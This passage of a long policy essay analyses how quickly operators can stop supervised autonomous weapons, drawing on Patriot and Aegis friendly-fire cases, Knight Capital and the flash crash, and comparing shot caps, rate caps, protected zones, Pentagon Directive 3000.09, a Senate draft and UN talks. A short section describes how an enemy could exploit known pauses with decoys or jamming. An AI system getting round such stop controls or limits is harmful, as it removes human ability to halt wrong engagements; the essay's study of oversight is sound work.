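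Patriot's semi-automatic mode is practical for training crews to engage aircraft, because the operator has to make each decision. It is much less useful for ballistic missiles, which Hawley considers too fast and complex for people to engage manually. A crew could still work through a recorded missile attack slowly and compare its own identifications with the computer's.

Crews also need to practise as teams. After the Vincennes accident, the Navy spent more than ten years on research, which concluded that Aegis crews needed training in both flexible decision-making and teamwork. Yet in 2025 its investigators again found poor teamwork on an Aegis cruiser. One strike group official, who would have liked a group exercise longer than two days, told them the ships had never had enough time together to find out what didn't work.

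### What the Army changed after 2003

Hawley thinks the Army's most important change was accepting that Patriot is not always right. The Army also added oversight to the decisions that lead to a launch. Crews now train on incidents like those of 2003, and instructors teach them how to query the system about a track's classification and identification. These changes address the culture of trusting the system that the Army's investigators had criticised.

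However, the Army did not make training much longer and mostly added new material to old courses. Its personnel system still moved operators to other jobs before they became fully proficient. Hawley wrote this in 2017, so some of it may have improved since.

The Air Force took authority over Patriot launches after the second accident and kept it. This adds a second person to each decision, but that person may see the same false track.

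### What the Navy changed after Gettysburg

The Navy focused first on the equipment, spending money on Aegis and working with contractors to correct the identification fault across the fleet. A Navy officer told TWZ that the work was "on a path" to clearing the backlog of software problems, which suggests it was unfinished in December 2025. The Navy also began 15 training initiatives, led by its centre for surface and mine warfare. The admiral who oversaw the investigation advised sending the report to dozens of units.

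Fixing the identification system removes one cause of wrong engagements but does not help crews stop one faster. The training initiatives might, but the Navy has said little about what they contain. Crews on other ships can learn from the full report, but outside researchers have only the redacted version and cannot check whether the remedies match the causes.

Timed exercises would provide better evidence than a count of initiatives. *Dimensions of Autonomous Decision-making* (Stumborg, Roh and Rosen, 2021) recommends that autonomous systems record their inputs, actions and outcomes for later analysis. It also lists 565 questions about risk that the Pentagon could turn into contract requirements. A navy could use such records to determine when a hidden fault began, when someone first questioned it and when the last launch became impossible. It could then run the same exercise with the old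 and new displays, and require the contractor to show that the new displays shorten the delay.

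## Which limits work without waiting for the operator?

An automatic limit restricts the damage even if the operator does nothing. Better displays and drills can shorten the correction time, but they still depend on the operator to act. Financial markets have a long public record of using automatic limits, because trading software can lose large sums before anyone works out what is wrong.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

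On 1 August 2012 the American broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because of a fault in the software that sent its orders to stock exchanges. The software was supposed to split each customer's order into smaller ones and stop once it had filled that order. Instead it turned 212 small orders into more than 4 million trades in 45 minutes, or about 1,500 a second.

*In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, traces the failure to an old trading program that Knight stopped using in 2003 but left on its servers. The program used a counter to detect when an order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter elsewhere without retesting the program, which no longer stopped when an order was complete. In July 2012 a technician installed new software on seven of eight servers and missed the eighth. The new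 software reused a setting that had once switched on the old program, so when the first orders with that setting arrived, the eighth server started the old program.

Knight had therefore once had an automatic limit, and had disabled it by accident seven years before anyone found out.

Between 8:01 that morning and the market's opening at 9:30, an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails that named the old program. Nobody had designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. Soon after trading began, senior staff saw a large position building up in one account, but they could not quickly tell where the trades were coming from.

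In one attempted fix, Knight made the problem worse by removing the new software from the seven servers that were working correctly, which started the old program on those too. The company had no procedure for when its technicians should disconnect a faulty system from the market.

The account had a $2 million limit, but no software enforced it. Knight ended the 45 minutes with about $6.65 billion in unwanted positions, which had grown by an average of $2.5 million a second. An enforced limit would probably have stopped the trading within seconds. If the loss had stayed in proportion to the size of the positions, it would have been about $140,000.

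### The flash crash

The fall in American share prices on 6 May 2010 involved many firms' software. The Dow Jones index lost about 1,000 points in four and a half minutes and regained nearly all of them in the next 15, according to *The Flash Crash* (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016).

People still dispute the cause. The official report, which the LSE's business blog quotes, emphasised a mutual fund's program for selling 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed for 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, "without regard to price or time", so it sold faster when others traded faster. Fortune (2016) reported wide criticism of this account, including from the exchange where the contracts traded. American prosecutors later charged a London trader, Navinder Sarao, with placing large orders he meant to cancel, to move the price. Aldrich and colleagues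 questioned whether he could have caused the crash. When a judge sentenced him to a year of home detention, the Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020) reported only that his trades "may have contributed".

There is better evidence that an automatic pause in trading stopped the fall in futures. The price had dropped 12.75 points in half a second when the exchange's software paused trading for five seconds. Trading resumed slightly higher, and the price rose by more than 40 points in three minutes. These figures come from *Statement of Craig S. Donohue* (2010). Donohue ran the exchange's parent company and had an interest in crediting its software, but the timing supports his account.

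Individual shares had no such coordinated pause. The New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in the consulting company Accenture, and Donohue believes that orders then went to other exchanges that lacked similar protection. Less than two minutes later, an Accenture share sold for one cent.

*Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash* (Berman, 2010) gives a different explanation. Berman, an SEC official, said that trading firms had complained little about where their orders went, and that many had stopped trading because prices were moving too fast to trust or because they had reached their own risk limits. Those limits took effect at different times and in different ways. They protected each firm but made the market as a whole less stable, because each withdrawal left fewer buyers.

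### Trading halts, pre-trade limits and the missing referee

A trading halt responds to prices. American exchanges now keep each share within a band around its average price over the previous five minutes. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes. According to FINRA's *Guardrails for Market Volatility*, all other markets must observe the pause, which closes the gap that Donohue described. Trading across the whole market also halts at falls of 7, 13 and 20 percent, according to CME Group's *Understanding Price Limits and Circuit Breakers*. A market-wide halt existed in 2010 too, but at that time of day it required a 20 percent fall, and the Dow fell by just under 10 percent.

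A pre-trade limit blocks an order before it reaches the market. The SEC requires brokers to block orders that would exceed a preset amount of capital, that have an unreasonable price or size, or that look like duplicates. The SEC (2013) announced that Knight paid $12 million to settle the first case under this rule.

For weapons, the pre-trade limit is the better model because a missile hit, unlike a mistaken trade, can't be cancelled afterwards. A trading halt is also fair because it stops buyers and sellers together, whereas pausing a weapon doesn't stop the incoming missile.

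Stock exchanges can halt trading on both sides because a regulator has power over both. War has "no arbiter to call 'time out'", as Scharre puts it. A military can limit its own weapons but can't be sure that its enemy will do the same.

### A pause after a set number of shots

The simplest automatic limit stops the weapon after a set number of engagements, k, until a person renews consent. In the damage formula, k works like a smaller magazine:

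unintended engagements = min(k, M, 1 + floor(T/τ))

A weapon that pauses after two shots makes at most two unintended engagements, however slow the operator is. Another option is to slow the weapon down, which increases τ. The table compares these options for the 16-missile launcher, which normally fires every 4 seconds.

| Correction time | No limit | One shot every 15 seconds | Pause after two shots |
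|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 30 seconds | 8 | 3 | 2 |
| 60 seconds | 16 | 5 | 2 |
| Nobody stops it | 16 | 16 | 2 |

The pause does not help if the operator renews consent by reflex. Each careless renewal allows two more wrong engagements. The control should therefore show the operator some evidence of what the last two shots hit, or at least of what the next two would be aimed at.

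In a saturation attack, the launcher fires fewer missiles because it pauses for consent. Without a limit, it fires all 16 in the first minute. If the operator takes 5 seconds to renew consent after every two shots, it fires 14, and if the operator takes 10 seconds, it fires 10. If the operator is unconscious or busy elsewhere, it fires two. The operator could avoid most of the delay by renewing consent while the launcher still has an approved shot left, but an operator who does this every time has probably stopped checking.

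Whether the pause is worthwhile depends on where the weapon is used. If the operator needs 30 seconds to react, the pause prevents six wrong engagements in a failure with plenty of wrong targets. With 10-second renewals, it also means six fewer shots in a minute-long saturation attack. If each lost shot lets one missile through, and that does as much harm as one wrong engagement, the pause is worthwhile only where such failures are more common than such attacks. That may well be true for an armed drone patrolling in peacetime, but it is very unlikely for a warship in the Red Sea.

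No cap helps with the first wrong engagement. If the first target is an airliner, most of the harm has already happened by the time the weapon pauses.

### Fifty weapons with the same flaw

Fifty launchers with the same flaw and no limits could make 800 unintended engagements. Pausing each launcher after two shots would cut this to 100, which would still be a disaster even though every launcher obeyed its limit.

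A shared cap counts the shots of all 50 launchers. If the cap is ten, the whole group pauses after the tenth shot. But if the launchers only report their shots afterwards, all 50 could fire at once before the count reaches any of them. Each launcher would therefore have to get permission from the shared counter before firing, much as a pre-trade limit checks an order before it goes to the market. The launchers would then depend on a network that an enemy may jam. A shared cap could also leave one end of the front undefended after ten correct shots at the other, until someone raises the cap.

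Without a shared cap, a network can bypass the caps on individual launchers. When one launcher pauses, the network can pass its target to a neighbour, just as orders for Accenture shares may have moved to exchanges that were still trading. If the target is a friendly aircraft and the neighbour has the same flaw, the neighbour will shoot it down.

### A cap on the rate of fire

A rate cap slows the weapon without stopping it, so it suits places where a complete pause would be too dangerous. With one shot every 15 seconds, the launcher needs 225 seconds to empty its magazine instead of 60. An operator who needs two minutes to diagnose a fault could still stop the last seven missiles from launching.

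But the slower firing rate also limits the launcher in every real attack. A subsonic missile takes about 45 seconds to get from Phalanx's detection range to its firing range. In that time, the launcher could fire 12 missiles at its normal rate but only four at the slower one. A compromise would be to allow a few fast shots before slowing down, so that the launcher could respond to a small attack at its full rate.

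The rate matters less for guns because a single burst can do the damage, as in the Phalanx accidents. Limiting burst length might have reduced the number of rounds that struck a nearby ship, but too short a burst may not destroy a missile.

### Limits on area, time and target type

American autonomous weapons have mostly relied on limits that apply before the first shot. *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (Work, 2021) describes three: a library of approved targets, a limit on the search area and a limit on the search time. If an object does not match anything in the library, the weapon does not attack it.

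Robert Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, gives the CAPTOR mine as an example of a low-risk autonomous weapon. The US Navy fielded the mine in 1979 to torpedo enemy submarines. It lay in deep water, where there were no civilian objects, and did not attack ships on the surface. Friendly submarines knew where the mines were and stayed away. These limits left the mine few chances to hit the wrong target, even though nobody supervised it.

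The LOCAAS, a small flying weapon designed to find missile launchers, shows where these limits become inadequate. It could fly 70 miles and then search 62 square miles. It passed its tests, but the Pentagon never fielded it because the risk of an unintended engagement grew with the search area and the length of the mission. A data link would have let an operator intervene, but it would have added cost and given an enemy another weakness to attack.

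A smaller search area reduces the chance that LOCAAS will encounter something it would mistake for a target. Suppose civilian trucks that it would mistake for missile launchers are randomly scattered, with an average of one per 100 square miles. A search area of 62 square miles would have a 46 percent chance of containing at least one, compared with about 10 percent for an area of 10 square miles. But a real launcher is also more likely to be outside the smaller area.

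Commanders can control the surroundings as well as the weapon. Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020), in *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, recommend using such weapons only where there are no civilians, or keeping civilians out during the operation. Either condition is easier to meet at sea than in a city.

For air defences, a time limit could apply to automatic mode itself. If the mode switched off after ten minutes unless the crew renewed it, a crew that had forgotten it was on would be less likely to fire by accident, as a Patriot battery did in April 2003. However, the mode might also switch off in the middle of an attack. Extending it automatically while the weapon is firing could prevent that, but it would also keep a malfunctioning weapon in automatic mode for as long as it kept firing.

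A narrow target library has a different drawback, which is that it can leave out real threats. Criteria restricted to Iraq's missiles might have spared the British Tornado, but they could also have excluded a missile that nobody knew Iraq had. In a saturation attack, a weapon with a narrow library fires just as fast at the missiles that match its library and doesn't fire at the rest.

### C-RAM's double safeguard

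American bases use C-RAM (counter-rocket, artillery and mortar) to shoot down incoming rounds, often with friendly aircraft flying nearby. Its software creates a "Do Not Engage Sector" around each friendly aircraft. A person must also approve every target. An operator quoted by Scharre says this person checks that the target is a rocket or mortar round and that no friendly aircraft is in the engagement zone.

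C-RAM is therefore semi-autonomous when crews use it this way. Scharre compares the person to a circuit breaker in a financial market, because the person keeps one mistaken engagement from leading straight to the next. The protected sector could also work on a supervised weapon, where, unlike most other limits, it would prevent the first wrong engagement as well as later ones.

The sector works only if the system knows that the aircraft is there and that it is friendly. If the system relied on identification replies, an aircraft with a dead transponder, like the Tornado, would get no protection. A fixed lane for returning aircraft avoids this problem because the weapon doesn't fire at anything in the lane. But an enemy missile could use the lane too.

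Both versions weaken the ship's defense in a saturation attack. If a carrier's jets return while missiles are approaching, as they did around USS Gettysburg, protected sectors could cover the part of the sky the ship most needs to defend. Approving each target also takes too long in a large attack.

### Different software and staggered updates

A military could reduce shared failures by giving half its launchers different software. If it had 25 launchers on each version, and each launcher paused after two shots, a flaw in one version would cause at most 50 unintended engagements instead of 100. Flaws could occur more often with two versions, so the average damage over many years might not fall. But the worst case would be smaller, and half the launchers could keep defending while engineers repaired the others.

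Unlike a pause, fielding two versions does not reduce firing time in a saturation attack. The military must develop and test both versions in advance and teach crews the weaknesses of each. The versions may also differ less than intended, because two teams working from the same requirements and the same radar recordings can make the same mistake.

Staggered updates are cheaper, but they catch only flaws that appear quickly. Suppose five of the 50 launchers receive new software a month before the rest, and the software has a flaw that appears once in every 1,000 launcher-days. The trial would have only a 14 percent chance of revealing it. Meanwhile, the other 45 launchers would still have the old software's faults and might be less able to stop a new type of missile.

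Knight had staggered its update over several days, but this gave little protection because the stock exchange programme that needed the new software did not begin until 1 August. Mixing versions was also dangerous, because the same setting had a different meaning on the eighth server than on the other seven. Before relying on staggered updates, a military would need to test the old and new versions together and make sure it could safely return to the old one.

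### An enemy who knows about the pause

An enemy who learns that a weapon pauses after a certain number of shots could use decoys to trigger the pause, then attack before the crew authorizes more shots. Jamming could also disable a weapon that halts when it loses its link. These limits are safest when the enemy does not know exactly what they are, or when another weapon can fire while the first is stopped.

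Commanders can keep the number secret and change it from day to day. They can also arrange for neighbouring weapons to pause at different times. Staggered pauses conflict with a shared cap, which stops all the weapons together in case they have the same flaw. Commanders could therefore keep a different type of weapon, such as a gun with its own radar and software, outside the shared cap. The crew must know the current settings, or it may mistake a planned pause for a breakdown.

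### The limits compared

| Limit | What it protects against | What it doesn't prevent | Price in a saturation attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause after a set number of shots | Repeated errors by one weapon | The first errors; the same flaw in other weapons | Lost shots while the crew renews consent |
| Shared cap | The same flaw in many weapons | Errors up to the cap | One part of the force can use up everyone's shots |
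| Rate cap | Rapid errors before the operator reacts | A slow run of errors until the magazine is empty | Fewer shots in every large attack |
| Area, time and target limits | Wrong targets outside the limits | Lookalikes inside them | Real threats outside the limits get through |
| Protected zones | Attacks on known friendly aircraft or in fixed lanes | Attacks on unknown aircraft elsewhere | Missiles inside the zones get through |
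| Halt when the link is lost | Attacks that nobody can stop | Errors while the link works | Jamming can disarm the weapon |
| Different software | One flaw affecting the whole force | Mistakes that both versions share | Little during the attack; high costs beforehand |

A supervised drone could reasonably have most of these limits at once, because missing a target usually does little harm. A ship's last-line defensive gun can safely have far fewer. Protected zones are probably the best limit for it, as long as the ship's data on friendly aircraft is reliable.

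Whichever limits a military chooses, the part that counts shots or checks boundaries should be separate from the targeting software, preferably in hardware, so that one fault cannot disable both. Engineers should also test the limit after every update by making an unarmed weapon try to exceed it. A missing limit may cause no trouble until it is needed, as happened with Knight's missing counter between 2005 and 2012.

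## What do governments require, and is supervision enough?

American policy requires a way to stop an autonomous weapon, but neither that policy nor the drafts from the UN talks specify how quickly an operator must be able to stop one. A weapon that takes five minutes to stop could therefore meet the same written requirement as one that takes three seconds.

### What the Pentagon's directive demands

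The main American rule is Directive 3000.09, the 2023 policy that contains the official definitions of a supervised weapon and an unintended engagement. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This does not mean that a person must approve each shot, though people often read it that way. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out that the earlier version neither banned autonomous weapons nor contained the phrase "human in the loop". The same is true of the current version.

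The directive's definition of failure includes human error, jamming, decoys and unforeseen battlefield situations, as well as broken equipment and bad code. By this definition, the second Patriot shoot-down of 2003 was a failure even if the software did exactly what its designers intended. The armed services must minimise the probability and consequences of failure. But the Department of Defense says this means reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and it gives no figure for what is acceptable.

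The controls must make clear to a trained operator which actions the operator has to take and which the system will take by itself. They must also give feedback on the system's status and have clear procedures for switching functions on and off.

Weapons must also complete their engagements within a time and an area that match what the commander and operator intended. A weapon that cannot do so must end the engagement or prompt the operator for further input. This limit works even if the operator is slow, but it does not cap the number of shots. The 16-missile launcher from the damage model could fire all its missiles at friendly aircraft in one minute while staying within its permitted area and time.

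Before the military fields a weapon that needs senior review, tests must show that engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour, but the directive again sets no deadline. Reprogramming is the slower kind of correction, and it took Waymo 32 days after its two collisions with the same pickup.

Semi-autonomous weapons can also attack several wrong targets on one approval. The directive lets an operator approve a "specific target group", such as a particular flight of enemy aircraft. If the flight turns out to be eight friendly jets, one approval could lead to eight wrong engagements.

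### Which supervised weapons skip the senior review

Most autonomous weapons need the approval of three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. A supervised weapon is exempt if it defends against attacks that are too fast or too numerous for people to handle, fires only at equipment, and protects one of the following:

- a base with people in it;
- a ship, vehicle or aircraft with people aboard;
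- a deployed drone or other uncrewed vehicle.

An exempt weapon must still meet the general requirements for testing, controls and deactivation. Officials must document why the exemption applies, and commanders cannot use the weapon for another purpose without specific approval.

The exemption is reasonable for Phalanx, which navies have used for decades. It is harder to justify for a new weapon, because it depends on what the weapon defends, regardless of whether its software is familiar. ARI notes that older systems such as Aegis and Patriot follow written rules that engineers can trace, while machine-learning systems can give wrong answers with high confidence when conditions differ from their training data. Maven, the Pentagon's image-analysis programme, initially had representative data only from the Middle East, and it was of little use over Ukraine until its developers added satellite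 images from there. A new defence for drone boats could have the same weakness and still qualify for the exemption.

The deputy defence secretary can also waive the senior review for urgent military need. Human Rights Watch wants the Pentagon to limit these waivers and make the reviews transparent. It also notes that the directive does not apply to the CIA, which has used armed drones.

An update of the directive was pending in July 2026, according to Just Security. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued it since.

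### The Senate committee's draft

A directive is easier to change than a law. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft of the annual defence bill that would write much of the directive into law. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the draft also tries to define "appropriate levels of human judgment", which the directive never did. Systems would have to

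- allow human operators to supervise them;
- include ways to intervene or end an engagement;
- have fail-safe mechanisms that enable manual control;
- give controllers adequate monitoring data;
- keep records of the data and logic behind target selection.

The draft urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons technology and would create a command for robotics and autonomous systems. It would also ban the use of autonomy or AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

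The most useful provision for correction time may be an incident repository covering system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The public record has almost no cases in which an operator stopped a weapon in time. A repository could supply them if it recorded when the error began, when someone noticed it and when the weapon stopped.

The law would require the Pentagon's office for operational testing to check that the weapons work against an enemy who adapts to them, but the Pentagon's budget request for the year would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

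After the committee approved the bill, the full Senate still had to pass it and agree on a common text with the House of Representatives. The Pentagon memo of 30 November on the Autonomous Warfare Command still allowed for Congress not acting on a new command, which suggests that the bill had not become law by then.

### The UN talks

The international talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. A group of government experts spent three years on possible rules for lethal autonomous weapons and adopted its report on 4 September 2026.

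The report's definition covers any combination of weapons and technology that can find, choose and attack a target without its operator stepping in, and kill someone in doing so. The definition depends on what the weapon can do, so a supervised weapon probably qualifies even when someone is ready to stop it. A gun designed to shoot down missiles, such as Phalanx, probably qualifies too, since it can kill people and has done so.

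*Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) points out that "the system" is hard to define in advance when weapons are networked. One sensor may find a target, a separate computer may confirm it and a third unit may fire, and the combination can change from one engagement to the next. This also makes the system hard for an operator to stop, because the network can still give the target to another launcher after one is switched off.

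An earlier draft, the group's *Rolling text* (2025) of 18 December, has the clearest language on stopping a weapon. It calls on states to ensure that people can deactivate these weapons "in a timely manner and/or" that the weapons can destroy, deactivate or neutralise themselves. Because of the "and/or", a drone that destroyed itself after two hours would comply even if nobody could stop it before then. The draft also recommends limiting the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements that a weapon can carry out by itself. The limit on engagements is the cap on shots from the previous section, and it goes further than the American directive.

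While delegates were still revising the text, Human Rights Watch (2026) urged them to keep its language on the ability to deactivate or neutralise the weapon. After the report was adopted, Austria complained that a few delegations had made fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs were missing, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The adopted report requires human judgement and control, but governments disagree about what that means. Türkiye said the text should not be read as demanding constant direct control, according to another United Nations transcript. Russia wants each state to choose its own methods of control.

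One delegation, according to a United Nations transcript, responded to a proposal that people should be able to act on their judgement throughout a weapon's operation. It argued that a person would probably be unable to intervene meaningfully in air defence against threats that arrive within seconds. This is a fair objection to requiring control over every shot, but it is less convincing against requiring a stop control, because a person who is too late to prevent the first shot may still prevent later ones.

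The member states met in Geneva in November to decide what to do with the report. Opposition from the United States, Russia and others kept them from starting negotiations on a binding treaty, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). On 21 November they gave the experts two more years, 2027 and 2028, to write an instrument, and put off deciding whether it will be binding. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

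### What Washington and Beijing said in November

Presidents Trump and Xi also discussed AI in Shenzhen that month. Afterwards the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. According to China's account, which Catherine Thorbecke quoted in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

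Neither statement specifies what the person must be able to do. An officer who approves each target is "involved" in the decision to fire, but so is a MANTIS crew that switches its guns on and then watches. The statements would matter more if the two governments agreed on which kind of involvement they meant.

| Text | Status | Way to stop the weapon | Other limits | Maximum time to stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
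| Directive 3000.09 | US policy since January 2023; update pending in July 2026 | Clear procedures for deactivating functions | Time and area that match the commander's intentions | None |
| Senate committee draft | Approved in committee, June 2026 | A way to intervene or end an engagement | Monitoring data and records of target selection | None reported |
| UN experts' draft of December 2025 | Not binding; revised in 2026 | Timely deactivation, self-deactivation or both | Target types, time, area and number of engagements | "Timely", with no figure |

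### Limiting the damage or controlling each shot

Scharre argues that an operator who can stop the weapon limits the damage, even if they may be unable to prevent the first wrong engagement. This holds arithmetically whenever the operator acts before the weapon runs out of ammunition or targets, though the accident record neither confirms nor refutes it.

Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts, who also compiled the catalogue of air-defence systems, are much more sceptical. In *Meaning-less Human Control* (2021), they argue that decades of automation in air defence have gradually made a minor human role seem normal, so that operators now mostly approve the machine's decisions. To have real control, operators need to understand how the system chooses targets, know what is happening around them and be able to question the machine's output. UNIDIR's 2016 paper on accidents also expresses doubt that supervision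 gives people much control in practice.

These views conflict less than they seem to, because Bode and Watts ask whether a person really makes the decision to fire, while Scharre asks how many wrong engagements follow a bad decision. An operator who had no influence on the first shot could still reduce the number of wrong engagements from 16 to 3.

But the problems that Bode and Watts describe also make the operator slower. Someone who does not understand how the weapon chooses its targets will take longer to see that it has chosen badly. In the experiments described earlier, people acted within about three seconds when the signal was clear and they knew what to do, but many people supervising steady automation missed its failures. Scharre is right about what a good crew can achieve, but Bode and Watts are probably closer to the truth about a crew trained the way Patriot crews were before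 2003, unless a pilot radios the operator that something is wrong.

### Where do the five seconds come from?

ARI proposes that Congress require at least five seconds for a human decision before any autonomous lethal engagement. Commanders could waive the rule if they notified Congress, and defensive systems that must respond without delay would be exempt.

ARI bases the five-second figure on research into how quickly people understand a new situation. It says people need at least about three seconds to gain even minimal awareness and keep improving until about seven, after which extra time helps less and less. ARI acknowledges that five seconds is therefore near the bottom of the useful range.

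In one of the two studies it cites, *How Much Time Do Drivers Need to Obtain Situation Awareness?*, Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017) showed 34 people animated clips of traffic lasting between 1 and 20 seconds. The participants then placed the cars on a map of the road and estimated their relative speeds. Their placement stopped improving once the clips reached 7 to 12 seconds, but their speed estimates were still improving at 20 seconds.

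So the study gives some support for a minimum of a few seconds, but not for five seconds in particular. The speed result is also a problem for the proposal, because an air-defence operator often has to judge an object by how it moves. And the participants only had to describe what they saw. They weren't asked to catch a wrong label, which a weapon operator has to do.

The Patriot accidents are also weak support. ARI writes that the operator in the Tornado shoot-down had less than ten seconds, and concludes that at such speeds it makes no difference whether a weapon is in automatic or manual mode. But the British board of inquiry found that the crew had about one minute. That is twelve times the proposed minimum, and the crew still fired at a friendly aircraft because they believed their display.

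It is also unclear what happens if the operator does nothing for five seconds. ARI says that the rule would make semi-autonomous operation the default, which implies that the weapon would keep waiting for approval. In that case the main safeguard would be the need for approval, and the five seconds would only keep the operator from approving by reflex. If the weapon instead fires once the time is up, the rule only gives the operator a short time to veto the shot, as a Crotale operator has.

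A veto period of this kind would help fast operators much more than slow ones. Suppose the 16-missile launcher has to wait five seconds after selecting its first target, then fires every four seconds as usual. An operator who recognises the mistake on the screen and stops the launcher within three seconds of that selection prevents every wrong engagement. An operator who takes 30 seconds allows seven, compared with eight without the wait.

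The rule also counts time per engagement, although one operator may supervise many weapons. If 12 drones select targets at once, the operator has less than half a second for each. In the earlier queueing example, an operator who was busy only half the time took an average of ten seconds just to look at a new alert. A law for drone swarms would need to limit how many decisions reach one person at a time, or make the drones wait until that person has answered.

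The exemption for urgent defence would cover nearly every supervised weapon now in service, and it may be broader than necessary. Even against a missile flying at twice the speed of sound, Phalanx has about 7 seconds between lock-on and opening fire, so a five-second veto would not delay the first shot. It could delay later shots in a large attack, because the gun has to move to the next missile at once.

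ARI wants operators to have more than the five-second delay: training, displays that show the basis for the machine's recommendation, and commanders who expect them to question it. It would also require developers to document an AI system's known failure modes and training data before the Pentagon buys it. This documentation could help operators more than the delay would, because an operator who knows how the software tends to fail needs less time to recognise a failure.

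### Human judgment before the weapon is switched on

A January 2026 monograph from the US Army War College recommends that policymakers define human judgment across the whole engagement, including decisions about where to send the weapon, what it may attack and when to switch it on, instead of concentrating on what an operator can do after activating it. CNA, a research organisation that works for the US Navy, similarly argues for safeguards throughout the targeting process instead of relying on one person at the end.

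This approach gives people more time to prevent mistakes. A commander planning a mission has hours to find out when friendly aircraft are due back, while an operator facing an unknown track may have ten seconds. Before the USS Gettysburg accident, the cruiser's crew had taken no part in planning the air strike from which the jets were returning. A few minutes of planning the day before might have helped more than a faster stop control.

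But early judgment cannot deal with problems that nobody foresaw. No planner in 2003 expected interference to produce a false ballistic missile track just as a battery came to "ready". Someone has to be able to stop the weapon when the plan turns out to be wrong. A military could also use the broader definition to excuse poor supervision, by pointing to the human judgment that went into the weapon before it fired on the wrong aircraft.

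### What if the machine makes fewer mistakes?

Requiring more human control makes things worse if people make more mistakes than the machine. Russia told the UN meeting that autonomous weapons could reduce harm under the law of war. Russia has an interest in avoiding new rules, but that doesn't make the argument wrong. People decided to fire on Iran Air Flight 655, on the jets returning to the USS Truman and, reportedly, on the three F-15Es over Kuwait.

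A supervised weapon can make several wrong engagements in each failure, so a lower error rate than a person's is not enough to ensure less harm. Suppose a person who approves each shot realises the mistake after the first one, while the supervised 16-missile launcher keeps firing until its operator stops it. If the operator takes 30 seconds, each failure causes eight wrong engagements, so the launcher must fail less than one-eighth as often as the person to do less harm on average. That threshold is one-third if the operator takes ten seconds, and one-sixteenth if nobody stops the launcher.

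A slow operator therefore needs a more accurate machine. The comparison also depends on people learning from their first mistake, which they don't always do. If the person approving the shots made three wrong engagements per failure, as the pilot over Kuwait reportedly did, the launcher with the 30-second operator would need to fail only about a third as often.

The calculation leaves out the incoming missiles that get through while a person decides whether to fire, and that risk is the best argument for automatic fire on a ship. It also leaves out software faults that many launchers share.

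Nobody has published error rates good enough to settle the question for real weapons. The rates for people and machines would have to come from the same situations, since a machine that outperforms people against missiles over open water may do worse than them near a civilian airport. Testers could run crews and software through the same recorded attacks, including some with friendly aircraft and faulty transponders, and count how many mistakes each makes.

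### The case for prohibition

In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross proposes prohibiting autonomous weapons that target people and allowing the rest to attack only objects that are military by nature, such as missiles, tanks, military radars and warships. The second rule would forbid an autonomous weapon from attacking a civilian bus that soldiers had used earlier in the day, because the bus might have gone back to carrying civilians before the weapon struck.

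The ICRC doubts that such weapons could be used against people in any realistic combat situation without a serious risk of breaking the law. A soldier may be wounded or trying to surrender, and the weapon would have to recognise this. The ICRC also worries that police forces and armed groups would acquire the weapons.

The evidence on reaction times strengthens this argument. A soldier can drop a rifle and raise both hands in a second or two, less time than the average driver needed to take over from the automation. Even an attentive supervisor would often be too late to save that soldier, though they might prevent further shots.

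Militaries would also lose fairly little under the ban. People on foot move far more slowly than missiles, so an operator usually has time to approve an attack on a person, although a sentry post facing a sudden mass assault might be an exception.

The strongest objection to a ban is that it would be hard to verify. Whether a drone needs human approval to attack can depend on its software, which an inspector could not see by looking at the aircraft. A state that obeyed the ban could also face an enemy that secretly ignored it. Russia adds that existing law already covers these weapons and no further prohibitions are needed.

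The ICRC's proposed rules would leave most of today's air defences in service, so their risk of friendly fire would remain. The Patriot system that shot down the British Tornado had misidentified it as an anti-radiation missile, which is military by nature. The proposed rules would have allowed that engagement, so the Tornado's crew would have depended on other safeguards.
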